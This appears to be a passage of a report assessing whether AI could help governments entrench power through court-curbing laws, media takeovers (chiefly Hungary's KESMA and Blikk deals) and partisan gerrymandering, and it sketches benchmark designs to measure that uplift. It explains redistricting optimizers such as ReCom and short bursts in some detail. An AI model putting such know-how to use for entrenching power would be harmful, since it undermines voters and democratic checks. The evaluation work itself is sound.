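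A test could give participants the steps of a documented case in random order, without names or dates, and ask them to put the steps back in order and explain which ones depended on earlier ones. The usual method scores the order by comparing every pair of steps. Six steps make 15 pairs, and a participant who orders 12 correctly and 3 incorrectly scores (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.6. Random guessing scores zero on average.

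Asking participants to put Hungary's reforms in order and explain their choices would measure how well they understand what happened, which is not the same as good strategy. Leaders make mistakes, react to scandals and take opportunities as they arise, so the historical order may not have been the best one, and nobody can rerun the reforms in a different order to find out. Test designers should therefore give more weight to the explanations than to the exact order.

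### Predicting how judges will rule

Forecasting is the most measurable part of strategy because each forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Researchers were predicting rulings by computer long before language models. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used a random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Using only information available before each decision, their model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' individual votes across almost two centuries of cases.

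These figures are less impressive than they look, because the US Supreme Court overturns most of the decisions it agrees to review. Someone who always predicted a reversal would have been right well over half the time in most terms in recent years. On cases from the past century, the model beat a simple rule of this kind by only about 5%.

Legal experts do not necessarily predict court decisions better than statistical models. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a model's predictions with those of law professors and practising lawyers over a single term. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%, although they were about equally accurate on individual votes. The model used only a few basic facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from. Patterns in how judges vote evidently predicted outcomes better than a close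 reading of the legal arguments.

Court-curbing laws take away much of this advantage because there are few past cases to learn from, newly appointed judges have no voting record, and judges may behave differently when their own jobs are at stake. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for language models on this kind of case. Figures for ordinary cases may overstate accuracy. Some tests take the facts from the judgment itself, where the judges have already selected the facts that support their conclusion. A model's training data may also include accounts of the ruling.

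The right baseline for predicting rulings on court-curbing laws is the share that courts strike down. If courts struck down 75% of the laws in a test, a forecaster who always predicted that result would score 75% without reading anything. With 40 laws, a forecaster would have to get at least 35 right before luck became an unlikely explanation for beating the baseline. Few countries have produced enough of these rulings for a much larger test.

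Asking for probabilities gets more information out of each case. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for a law that the court strikes down and 0 for one that survives. Lower scores are better. In the same set of laws, a forecaster who gives every law a 75% chance of failing scores:

0.75 × (0.25)² + 0.25 × (0.75)² ≈ 0.19

Another forecaster who gives every law a 95% chance of failing scores about 0.23. Both forecasters are equally accurate because they predict the more likely result every time, but the second gets a worse score for being overconfident. This matters for advice to an office-holder, who may act differently on a 60% chance of losing than on a 95% chance. The score also treats close cases sensibly. The Israeli amendment was decided 8–7, so giving it an even chance would have been reasonable.

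### A test on past laws

Researchers could combine these ideas in a trial that uses only past court-curbing laws. Participants would point out the laws' weaknesses and predict how courts ruled on them. The laws and rulings are already public. Participants would not repair the texts, so the trial would produce nothing that an aggrandizer could introduce in a parliament.

Each participant would receive a set of laws with the names of countries, people and parties removed, along with the relevant parts of the constitution, the government's explanation of each law, and earlier rulings. Researchers would randomly assign participants to work with or without a language model, and would also test the model alone. Neither group could use the open internet, where a short search would reveal how the court ruled on each law, so both would use a fixed library of legal sources from before that ruling.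 The trial would therefore measure what AI adds to a good law library, not to a ministry's full resources.

The set should include laws that survived and ordinary reforms such as Brazil's higher retirement age. Otherwise participants would learn that every law in the test was abusive and that most failed.

The first task would be to list each law's most serious weaknesses, up to perhaps five. Without a limit, a participant with AI could submit fifty and include the right ones by chance. A good answer would include the Hungarian law's conflict with the rising general retirement age and the unchecked discretion the Polish law gives the president.

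The judgments can supply only part of the answer key. The EU court's 2012 judgment would not support a participant who warned that the Hungarian law threatened judicial independence, yet the same court struck down the Polish law on that ground seven years later. A panel of constitutional lawyers should therefore add sound objections that the judges never reached, and should do so before seeing any participant's answers.

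Participants would then make two forecasts, the first from the legal materials alone. Before the second, they would learn how many judges would hear the case, who had appointed them, how they had voted before and how many votes it would take to strike the law down. The first forecast would show how well participants judge the text, and the change between the two would show how well they use political information. For the Mexican amendment, participants who learned that a challenge needed eight of eleven votes to succeed should have raised their estimate of the amendment's chance of survival. If AI improved only the first forecast, it would be helping with law but not with strategy.

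Removing names will not disguise famous cases. Anyone who followed the dispute in Poland would recognise a law that retires Supreme Court judges at 65 unless the president lets them stay, and so would most language models. Researchers could change the details, but the details often decide the case. For example, an eight-year cut in the retirement age may be disproportionate even if a one-year cut is not. A better approach would be to ask every participant and model to name the country after finishing, and to report the recognised cases separately.

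Adding participants would not make up for a shortage of laws. A trial with 300 people and ten laws would measure AI's effect on those ten laws quite precisely, but the result might not hold for others. The test would also miss laws that were never challenged in court, because there are no rulings on them. Those laws, which nobody thought worth fighting or opponents were afraid to fight, may include the most successful court-curbing laws.

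The test would also miss anything that a government does outside the text. It would not measure whether AI helps someone win over a wavering legislator or predict how the public will react, and it can't score what happens after a ruling. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal would strike down a law would get full credit, even though the government refused to publish the decision. Some bills also weaken a court without becoming law. In March 1937, while Roosevelt's plan was before Congress, the US Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage after years of striking down similar protections. Historians still argue about whether the plan caused the change. If it did, the bill achieved much of its purpose without passing, and no court ever ruled on it.

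## Changes in who owns the media

Changes in media ownership often leave researchers much less public text to grade than court-curbing laws do. A government can gain friendly coverage when a private owner sells a newspaper to one of its allies, and the documents for such a sale are ordinary contracts, most of which stay private.

### How governments gain friendly owners

The simplest route is for an allied business to buy the outlet. Szakacs and Dunai (2018) reported that dozens of Hungarian newspapers and broadcasters critical of Viktor Orbán had changed owners in recent years, and that public dissent had fallen as a result.

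The state can also help pay for a takeover. In 2018 the Turkish conglomerate Demirören, close to President Erdoğan, bought the Doğan group's newspapers and television channels with a loan from the state-owned Ziraat Bank. In Poland, the state-controlled oil company Orlen agreed in 2020 to buy Polska Press, which published most of the country's regional dailies.

State advertising can then keep a friendly outlet in business. In some months, pro-government outlets in Hungary received as much as 76% of the state's advertising spending, according to Index's *Hungarian Constitutional Court approves exempting pro-government media from antitrust regulation* (2020). Regulators can also deny licences to critical outlets. In 2020, Hungary's media regulator refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, and the station went off the air the next year.

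Large media mergers normally need approval from a competition authority, and sometimes from a media regulator. A government that wants such a merger to go ahead can exempt it from review.

### Hungary's KESMA foundation

In November 2018, businessmen close to Fidesz donated their media companies in a single afternoon to a new foundation known by its Hungarian initials, KESMA. It gained nearly 500 outlets by Index's count, including every regional newspaper and the only national commercial radio station. Szakacs and Dunai put the number at more than 400. CEETV reported an estimate that KESMA had 40% of the turnover in news and public affairs.

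Hungary's competition authority received notice of the takeover on 28 November (GVH, 2020) and had eight days to decide whether to open an inquiry. On 5 December, two days before the deadline according to Index (2018), Orbán's government issued a decree declaring the deal a "merger of strategic importance at a national level", so the authority could not review it. The government could do this because Fidesz had passed an amendment in 2013 that lets it exempt a merger in the public interest.

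The decree did not explain what the public interest was. In a separate statement, the Government Communication Centre (2018) said that the aim was to save the printed press, particularly in the counties, and that the government had already used the power twenty times.

Opponents lost twice in court. In December 2019, a Budapest court ruled that the authority had no competence to examine the merger, even though KESMA had notified the authority of it before the decree. A quarter of the members of parliament also challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in June 2020. The judges reasoned that only the government can determine what is in the public interest. They also presumed that the decree's redundant second use of the word "merger" had a meaning, and concluded that the public interest was the merger itself.

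The decree shows how little drafting can matter. A better text could hardly have achieved more, even though this one was short, gave no reasons and contained a clumsy repetition. The court then treated that repetition as the missing reason.

KESMA depended far more on Fidesz holding power. Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026, and within two months KESMA's publishing company, Mediaworks, was reportedly dismissing about 400 journalists (Newstream, *To, co drželo Orbána u moci 16 let, se zhroutilo*). It closed news sites and, according to mfor.hu's *Hamar padlót fogott a propaganda, de a java még hátravan*, stopped printing three county papers. The investigative site Átlátszó examined state communications spending and concluded in *Állami milliárdok nélkül durván veszteséges lett volna a Mediaworks, a TV2* (2026) that Mediaworks would have made heavy losses without state money.

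The closures are better evidence that Mediaworks depended on the state than its 2025 loss is. *14 milliárdos mínuszban zárta a tavalyi évet a Mediaworks* (444, 2026) reports that the company lost 14 billion forints in 2025 on revenue of 57.9 billion (roughly €150 million), after a small profit in 2024. But Orbán was in office throughout 2025, and revenue rose that year. "Other expenses" grew from 1.4 billion to 16 billion forints, enough to account for the whole swing from profit to loss. The closures also give the government's defence some support, since they suggest that the county papers could not cover their own costs.

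### The sale of Blikk

In the second Hungarian case, which needed no decree, the media group Indamedia bought Ringier Hungary from its Swiss owner on 31 October 2025 for an undisclosed sum. The purchase included Blikk, the country's most popular tabloid, which had three million monthly online readers according to the press freedom group IPI. Indamedia already owned Index, the news site that had reported critically on the KESMA ruling. *A real-life test* (Polyák, 2025) says Index had become closely aligned with Fidesz by the time of the sale.

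Polyák warned that the government might exempt this deal as it had exempted KESMA, but no exemption was needed. Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR* explains that the competition authority did not review the merger because the companies' combined turnover was below 20 billion forints, the threshold for compulsory notification. Hungary's Media Council also declined to review it.

The two cases divide into steps that lawyers could do and steps that they could not:

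| Step | Legal work | What else it took |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 exemption power | Drafting an amendment to competition law | A parliamentary majority |
| Donations to KESMA | Foundation statutes, share transfers, the notification | Owners willing to give their companies away |
| 2018 decree | A few lines of text | Control of the government |
| Court cases | Written arguments | Judges who deferred to the government |
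| Keeping KESMA's outlets open | Advertising contracts | Public money, year after year |
| Purchase of Ringier Hungary | A purchase agreement, a check of the turnover threshold | The price, a willing seller and a passive regulator |

### Counting owners

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of every firm in a market. It runs from near zero, when many tiny firms compete, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. For five media companies with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the index is:

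30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

If the two largest companies merge, it becomes:

55² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 3,750

A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, in this case 2 × 30 × 25 = 1,500.

Suppose the two companies stay legally separate but both take orders from the same patron. The index stays at 2,250 if it is calculated by legal owner, but rises to 3,750 if it is calculated by who is really in control. An analyst who relies on the company register will miss the entire change.

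KESMA would have produced the opposite error. The index based on legal ownership would have jumped on the day of the donations, although the previous owners were already allies of the same party. Much of the political concentration had happened earlier, through separate purchases that may each have looked small.

Calculating the index also requires every owner's share, which published figures seldom provide. KESMA's estimated 40% alone contributes 1,600 points. The remaining 60% could add almost nothing if it were split among hundreds of small outlets, or 3,600 points if one rival held it all, so the total could be anywhere from about 1,600 to 5,200. None of these calculations would measure the influence a government gains over an independent outlet by threatening to withdraw state advertising.

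### The European test

Competition law aims to protect markets, so a merger can pass review even if it puts much of a country's news under one political influence. The European Media Freedom Act, a European Union regulation of 2024, tries to fill this gap. Since 8 August 2025, Article 22 has required member states to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism or editorial independence. Coimisiún na Meán's *Media mergers*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, lists what an assessment must consider:

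- the effect on media pluralism and the formation of public opinion
- safeguards for editorial independence
- whether the companies could survive economically without the merger
- the European Commission's annual findings on media pluralism and the rule of law
- any commitments that the companies offer

If a merger might affect the EU's internal market, the national regulator must consult the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators. The Board's opinion is not binding, but the regulator must take "utmost account" of it or justify departing from it. The Board can also act on its own initiative when nobody has consulted it.

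CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, found that only four countries had rules for a separate assessment of media mergers in 2025. Sixteen applied economic competition criteria alone, and the others had special procedures only for broadcasting. By mid-2026 the Commission had not published its guidelines on how to apply the Act's criteria. Hungary had asked the EU's top court to annul the whole Act, and the case was pending in January 2026, according to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026).

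The first decisions have differed. In Germany, regulators considered the Act's criteria when they reviewed the takeover of the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 by the Italian group Media for Europe. They cleared it in December 2025, mainly because it did not fundamentally change ProSiebenSat.1's position in the German market. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represented the buyer, calls this the first use of the new test.

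The Board's first opinion concerned Blikk and concluded in April 2026 that the sale posed risks to pluralism and editorial independence. Media Board's *Acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia poses risks to media pluralism* (2026) stresses that the sale extended Indamedia's reach to parts of the population where it had previously had little access. The opinion came more than five months after the sale and three days before the election, and could not undo the deal. Hungary's competition authority later opened its own inquiry, as MLex's *Indamedia-Ringier media merger faces Hungary probe after EU opinion* reports.

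In Belgium, by contrast, the publisher Rossel bought its rival IPM, which left it owning or co-owning every French-language printed daily in the country. If the co-owned titles count as Rossel's, the concentration index for that market is 10,000. The Board expressed concern but gave no formal opinion because it considered the case "essentially national in nature". The Belgian competition authority approved the purchase with light conditions.

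The Board probably treated the two cases differently because nobody in Hungary had reviewed the Blikk sale, which it listed among its reasons along with the country's wider pattern of ownership. It is hard to see why a near-monopoly in Belgium would be a more national matter than a Hungarian tabloid. Petrov's approach to court laws similarly takes account of the checks that remain. But two decisions are too few to establish a rule, so neither a lawyer nor a model can reliably predict how the Board will treat the next merger.

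### What AI might add

No published test seems to measure whether AI helps anyone buy up media companies, combine them or hide who owns them. The closest evidence is the takeover task in the Legal Agent Benchmark, because buying a newspaper group involves the same kind of contract review. Current models would probably speed up that review. They would also be unlikely to refuse, since a purchase agreement for a television station need not mention politics.

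AI would probably be of little help to a wealthy buyer, as with a government that has its own drafters. The main expense of KESMA, the Hungarian media foundation, was running it. AI could matter more in small deals, such as a mayor's ally buying a local radio station, where legal fees are a larger share of the price, but nobody has tested this.

Journalists and regulators may have more to gain from AI. They often must work out who controls a company from scattered registers, accounts and contracts, with far less money than the people they are investigating. The benchmark is a weaker guide to how much AI would help them, because they have to discover which documents exist.

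### A test of finding hidden control

Researchers could use past media deals to measure how much AI helps people identify who controls a media company. Investigative journalists and staff from competition authorities would receive a set of deals and a fixed library of documents from the time: company registers, annual accounts, lists of directors, loan records and advertising contracts. They would say who controlled each company, how confident they were and which documents supported their answer. The researchers would randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and would also test the AI alone.

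The Hungarian advertising firm Atmedia would make a good example. It sold advertising time for public media and several private channels, and had revenue of more than 57 billion forints in 2025. 444's *Mészáros Lőrinc eladta a NER meghatározó reklámcégét Puch László bizalmasának* (2026) reports that a private equity fund belonging to businessman Lőrinc Mészáros's group had sole control of the firm from autumn 2023. A participant who identified only the fund would miss Mészáros's connection to the firm.

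In November 2026 a company that was three weeks old agreed to buy Atmedia. According to 444, the buyer's owner is a known associate of a former treasurer of the Socialist Party. These facts justify further questions, but they don't prove that anyone else controls the buyer. The right answer would be "not established", with a list of the records that could settle it. Without cases like this one, the test would reward participants who infer hidden control in every deal.

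False alarms matter because most deals are probably what they seem. In an invented example, a regulator sees 200 deals a year, of which 10 have a hidden controller. Without AI, its staff catch 80% of the hidden controllers and wrongly suspect 10% of the ordinary deals. They flag 8 real cases and 19 false ones, so about 30% of their suspicions are correct. With AI, they catch 90% but wrongly suspect 20%. They flag 9 real cases and 38 false ones, so only 19% of their suspicions are correct. The staff find one more hidden controller with AI, but they also investigate 19 more ordinary deals. Researchers should therefore report both error rates and the hours spent on each case.

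Participants could also calculate the concentration index by real controller. In the five-company example, someone who found the shared patron would report 3,750 and someone who missed it would report 2,250, so the difference would measure how much the missed connection mattered. Turnover thresholds allow a similar check, because merger rules generally add together the turnover of companies under common control. A buyer with 8 billion forints and a target with 9 billion would fall below Hungary's threshold, but a hidden sister company with 6 billion would bring the total above it and make a review compulsory.

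The answer key is the hardest part to build. Researchers should use deals where a court, a regulator or later filings established who was in control, although this excludes the best-hidden cases. Smaller or more recent deals are harder for a model to recognise than famous ones, but it is less often settled who controlled them.

A good score would show that AI helps people find hidden owners. It would be weak evidence of whether AI helps people hide ownership, which is a different task that researchers should not set. Better detection would not have stopped the two Hungarian deals. It was well known who was behind KESMA, and Indamedia announced its purchase. The competition authority had lost its power to examine the KESMA deal, and the Media Council chose not to examine Indamedia's. To estimate how much improved detection would help regulators, researchers would have to count the past deals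 that went through because an authority that was able and willing to act did not know who the real buyer was.

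## Drawing district maps for advantage

District maps are easier to grade than anything else an aggrandizer might want. A finished map is a list that assigns every precinct (the small area for which officials report votes) to a district. A computer can check the list against the legal rules, apply past votes to it and count the seats. It can also generate thousands of other maps of the same state for comparison, which can't be done for a court bill.

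Gerrymandering means drawing districts to favour a party or group. WTOP News' *The US has a long history of changing voting districts* (2026) describes the two common methods. The party in charge can spread its opponents' voters thinly across many districts ("cracking") or crowd them into a few ("packing").

### The problem in numbers

For a computer, a state is a network. Each precinct is a point with a population and a voting record, and a line joins each pair of neighbours. Drawing a map means sorting the points into the required number of districts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, give the two basic conditions in this form: each district must be connected, and its population must fall within a set tolerance of the average. State law may add more, such as keeping cities whole. A party that wants the largest advantage looks for the map that satisfies all of these conditions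 and maximizes:

Expected seats = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each P is the party's chance of winning one of the n districts.

Suppose a state has 50 precincts with equal numbers of voters, and each precinct votes entirely for one party. The law requires five districts of ten precincts each. One party has 20 precincts, or 40% of the vote. If the mapmaker divides them 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 among the districts, the party wins three of the five seats. It can't win four, because that would take 24 precincts.

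The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes cast. Wasted votes are those cast for a loser and those a winner receives beyond half of the district's total. In this example, the opponent wastes four precincts' votes in each of the three districts it loses 6–4 and in each of the two it wins 9–1, for a total of 20. The party wastes one precinct's votes in each of the five districts, for a total of 5. The gap is (20 − 5) ÷ 50, or 30%.

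| Split of the party's 20 precincts | Seats won | Party wastes | Opponent wastes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 of 5 | 20 | 5 | 30% against the party |
| 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% in its favour |
| 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 3 of 5 | 5 | 20 | 30% in its favour |

The even split shows a weakness of the measure. If the party's supporters live evenly all over the state, almost any map will give it no seats and a gap of 30% against it, even if nobody intended this. With equal turnout in every district, the gap depends only on the share of seats and the share of votes:

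Gap = (60% − 50%) − 2 × (40% − 50%) = 30%

Nothing in the formula describes where people live, so the gap alone can't distinguish a gerrymander from an accident of geography.

Real precincts contain both parties' voters, and vote shares change from one election to the next, so a map that wins many seats narrowly can fail badly. In an invented example, a party expects 53% of the vote in each of three districts, and results vary around that forecast with a standard deviation of four points. The party has about a 77% chance of winning each district, or 2.3 expected seats. If it moves voters so that it expects 57% in two districts and 45% in the third, it can expect only about 2.0 seats. But districts often swing together, and if all three do, the first map has a 23% chance of losing every seat and the second only 4%. Test designers therefore have to state whether they reward the average result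 or protection against a bad year.

Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that better data have made "dummymanders", gerrymanders that backfire on the party that drew them, unlikely. Better data can improve the forecast for each district but can't remove the risk of a national swing. Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, think Texas and North Carolina may already be vulnerable to such a swing, because their mapmakers moved Republican voters out of safe districts to create more Republican-leaning ones.

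### How the algorithms search

Even in the invented state, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to sort 50 precincts into five groups of ten, though most break the rule that districts must be connected. Texas has more than 9,000 precincts and 38 districts, so programs have to sample the possible maps rather than generate them all. Wang writes that, according to the political scientist Tyler Simko, AI can generate nearly all of Texas's possible maps within an hour. That can't be right, and in the remarks Wang quotes directly, Simko speaks of thousands or tens of thousands of maps.

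Many of them use recombination, or ReCom, which DeFord, Duchin and Solomon introduced in *Recombination* (2019). It starts from any lawful map and repeats four steps:

1. Merge two neighbouring districts.
2. Draw a random spanning tree over the merged area. This is a set of links between neighbouring precincts that connects all of them without forming a loop.
3. Look for a link whose removal would leave two parts with nearly equal populations. If the tree has none, draw another tree.
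4. Cut that link, and make each part a new district.

In the invented state, two merged districts contain 20 precincts, so a tree has 19 links, and the program needs to cut one that leaves ten precincts on each side. Cutting any link of a tree leaves two connected pieces, so the new districts are always contiguous. They also tend to be compact, because a compact area has more spanning trees than a long, thin one. For example, four precincts in a square have four trees, while four in a row have only one.

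An older method, Flip, moves one border precinct at a time and needs far more steps than ReCom to reach a substantially different map. Most later work has refined ReCom. Its slowest step is drawing the tree, and *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025) describes versions that draw it faster. Other versions accept or reject each new map by a rule that controls how often different kinds of map appear, which matters when the sample will be used as evidence.

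ReCom moves randomly from one lawful map to another without favoring any of them. In *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts* (2020), Cannon and colleagues adapted it to search for maps that better meet a chosen goal. Their method runs ReCom for a few steps, keeps the best map found so far, restarts from that map and repeats.

They illustrate the idea with a walker on a line who steps left or right at random. Without restarts, the walker makes no progress on average. If the walker returns after every burst of five steps to the rightmost point reached in that burst, each burst gains 1.375 steps on average, so 100 steps gain about 27. The steps are still random, so all of the progress comes from choosing where to restart.

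Cannon and colleagues looked for maps with many districts in which minorities form a majority. On maps for Louisiana's state House, short bursts found more such districts than random walks did, including walks biased towards the goal. They saw similar results in other states where minorities made up roughly 30% or more of the voting-age population. Where the share was below 20%, the results were too close to show which method worked better.

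A user can replace that goal with any other score. Kenny and colleagues used short bursts to maximize safe seats for the party that controls each state, counting a seat as safe if the party's presidential candidate won at least 53% of the two-party vote there in 2024. They ran the search more than two dozen times per state because a single run can end on a map that no small change improves, even though much better maps exist. McCartan extended the method to several goals at once in *Finding Pareto Efficient Redistricting Plans with Short Bursts* (2023), so a user can see, for example, how much compactness they would give up for an extra seat.

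None of these searches proves that it has found the best map. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) notes that finding the true maximum number of majority-minority districts is generally intractable for a whole state. The study uses short bursts to stand in for a determined mapmaker, with 100 parallel runs of 100,000 steps (500 runs for Georgia). Kenny and colleagues also added hand-drawn gerrymanders that people had posted on Dave's Redistricting, a free mapping website, which suggests that their optimizer did not always beat a skilled amateur.

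### How map ensembles reveal bias

A map ensemble is a large set of lawful, computer-generated district maps that researchers compare with the map they are studying. Unlike the efficiency gap, this comparison accounts for where voters live, because every map in the set has the same voters in the same places.

Suppose a program draws 10,000 maps of the invented state without using voting data. The party wins no seats on 1,000 of them, one seat on 5,500, two on 3,460 and three on 40. Only 0.4% of these neutral maps give the party three seats, as the 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 split does, so chance and geography are poor explanations for that split. If 4,000 of the 10,000 maps had given the party three seats, the same split would look ordinary, although its efficiency gap would still be 30%.

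An optimizer searches for maps that are rare in a neutral sample, so the more a map favours the party, the more it tends to stand out. The same is true even if a party has a neutral program draw 1,000 maps and adopts the most favourable one. That map will usually rank in the top fraction of a percent of any new neutral sample.

Courts have accepted this kind of evidence. In November 2025, a Utah judge threw out a congressional map drawn by the state's Republican legislature, under a ban on partisan gerrymandering that voters had approved in 2018. Wang reports that the judge cited an analysis that found the map to be "more Republican than over 99% of expected maps drawn without political considerations".

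The comparison depends on the rules researchers give the program. Kenny and colleagues built two national ensembles, one that followed the Voting Rights Act as courts used to interpret it and one that ignored race. The race-blind maps gave Republicans about 1.1 more seats nationally than the other ensemble, with considerable uncertainty. Although both ensembles are nonpartisan, a map could look slightly more biased when compared with one than with the other. An expert for either side in a lawsuit can dispute the choice of rules, and a model that helps with the code will not settle which rules a court should accept.

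### What American law now allows

An ensemble can show that a map is extreme, but in the United States an extreme map is often legal. In *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the 2019 ruling that ended the Wisconsin case, the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. State courts can still decide them under state constitutions, although WTOP News notes that some, including North Carolina's Supreme Court, have ruled that they also lack the authority. That court had earlier ruled against gerrymanders, and the methods for detecting bias did not change before it reversed those rulings. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the court reversed them at the request of Republican legislative leaders after judicial elections made it more conservative, and the legislature enacted gerrymandered maps again in late 2023.

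On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court loosened another constraint in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had often required states to draw districts in which minority voters could elect their preferred candidates. The court struck down Louisiana's map, which had two majority-Black districts, and held that Section 2 creates liability only when the evidence strongly suggests that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that proving such a motive is "well-nigh impossible".

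Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion describes a map-drawing algorithm with required settings, such as the number of districts and the permitted population differences. The legislature can then add goals and rank them, and Alito lists promoting "the prospects of a particular political party" among the permissible ones. Under federal law, a legislature may therefore openly tell its mapmaker to maximize one party's seats.

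Challengers under Section 2 must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. The court reasons that computers make this easy if such a map exists. Algorithms can help. Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025), mathematicians and computer scientists at Tulane University, had argued in a brief in the same case that they could produce a Louisiana plan that satisfied Section 2 and other criteria.

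The better a state optimizes its own map, the fewer alternatives can match it. No program can search every possible map of a state, so a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, although the court lets judges infer nearly that. The ruling therefore makes good optimization more valuable to both sides, and most of all to challengers, who must now match the state's seat count under an extra restriction.

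### The redraws of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw theirs early to protect the party's narrow majority in the House of Representatives. California's Democrats responded with a new map, which voters approved, and other states followed. O'Kruk, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking states' unprecedented redistricting efforts*, found that Republicans had more opportunities to redraw maps, because they fully controlled more states and many Democratic states had assigned redistricting to independent commissions. By late September 2026 ten states had adopted new maps outside the normal cycle, according to Linderman (2026), in *Redistricting Tracker*.

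Kenny and colleagues estimated the effect of the new district lines. They applied the same votes, from the 2024 presidential election, to each set of maps, so any difference in results comes from the boundaries. They counted a district as competitive if the Democratic share of the vote was between 45% and 55%.

| Maps | Republican seats | Democratic seats | Competitive seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 2024 | 230 | 205 | 91 |
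| For 2026, with redraws up to 15 June | 236 | 199 | 75 |
| Every state optimized, from 2028 | 226 | 209 | 59 |
| The same, without six states where barriers are high | 239 | 196 | 67 |

If every state gerrymandered as hard as it could, Republicans would have ten fewer seats than on the 2026 maps. If Arizona, Colorado, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington kept their present maps while the other states gerrymandered as hard as they could, Republicans would gain three. Both scenarios use the same optimizer, so the 13-seat difference comes from who has the authority to redraw. The number of competitive seats falls in both scenarios, which matters for entrenchment because a member in a safe seat is hard to remove at a general election, whichever party wins nationally.

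Politics and law, rather than a lack of technical skill, stopped several redraws. Virginia's Democrats wanted a map that, according to Pirate Wires (2026), would have turned a 6–5 majority in the state's delegation into 10–1. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had put the necessary amendment on the ballot illegally. Kenny and colleagues also cite Indiana and South Carolina as signs that some Republican states may decline to go further.

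### What language models add

The sampling programs generate maps by following rules. None of the algorithms described so far is a language model, and the main ones predate ChatGPT. News coverage often doesn't make this distinction clear. Wang calls the sampling programs "AI" and compares them to ChatGPT, wrongly saying that they train on millions of maps.

Paul Mitchell, who drew California's new map, told Wang that AI helped guide the process. In his examples, a program shows that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than it could have, or that it splits 60 cities when computer-drawn maps usually split 34. An ensemble of computer-drawn maps can provide both facts without a language model. Mitchell finished in three weeks, while the usual process takes up to six months, but that process includes collecting the views of many local leaders. The shorter time is therefore weak evidence that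 AI of any kind helped.

Florida's case is even less informative. Governor Ron DeSantis supplied a map intended to give Republicans four more seats, and the legislature adopted it two days later. His staff would not explain to lawmakers how it had been drawn. There seems to be no documented case of a language model drawing a map that a state enacted, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because these processes are so secret.

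Language models could still help with the work around the algorithm:

The clearest example of AI helping with redistricting code comes from Kenny and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the code that ran their simulations on a computing cluster and GPT-5.5 to improve the code for their charts. They are experts who already had specialised redistricting software, so the models saved them some routine programming. A novice might gain much more, because getting published software to run is often the hardest step for someone who has never used it.

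**Data preparation.** Votes are reported by precinct and population by census block, and block boundaries change every ten years, so someone has to match the two datasets. A mistake in the matching is dangerous because the finished map can look lawful but use the wrong vote data. A model that writes the matching code could save days of work or introduce an error that its user never notices.

**Explanation and legal justification.** A model can turn an ensemble's output into a report for legislators and draft the record of what the legislature wanted. That record has mattered more since *Callais*, because challengers must match the state's stated political goals. Kenny and colleagues note that Tennessee's lawmakers openly cited partisan aims when they broke up a majority-minority district in Memphis. Because sponsors may have a legal reason to admit their aim, concealment is a weaker sign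 of entrenchment in American redistricting than elsewhere.

Asking a chatbot for a whole map works less well. In WBRZ's *Wise or a political novice?*, a reporter asked ChatGPT for a congressional map of Louisiana after *Callais*. In 3.7 seconds it produced one with five Republican districts and one Democratic district. The map looked coherent to the reporter, but the article doesn't mention anyone checking the district populations. Greg Rigamer, a political data consultant, tried the same with Google's Gemini. Some of its districts were in separate pieces and others were far too small. Gemini fixed the separated districts when he pointed them out.

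These were informal attempts by two people, and Rigamer knew what to look for. They are little evidence of how well a coding agent would do, meaning an AI system that can download census data, run an optimizer and check the result before showing it. Such an agent would probably avoid both of Gemini's mistakes, since a few lines of code can detect them.

### Agentmandering

The most detailed published test of language models in redistricting aims to make maps fairer. A program can generate thousands of lawful maps, and Li and colleagues worry that a party can pick one that favours it. They propose a negotiation based on a 2017 protocol called Choose-and-Freeze.

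Two language-model agents play a Republican and a Democrat. In each round, the ReCom algorithm draws 100 maps of the part of the state that is still undivided. One agent chooses a map, and the other picks one district from it to make permanent. They then swap roles and continue with the remaining territory until every district is fixed, so neither side controls the whole map.

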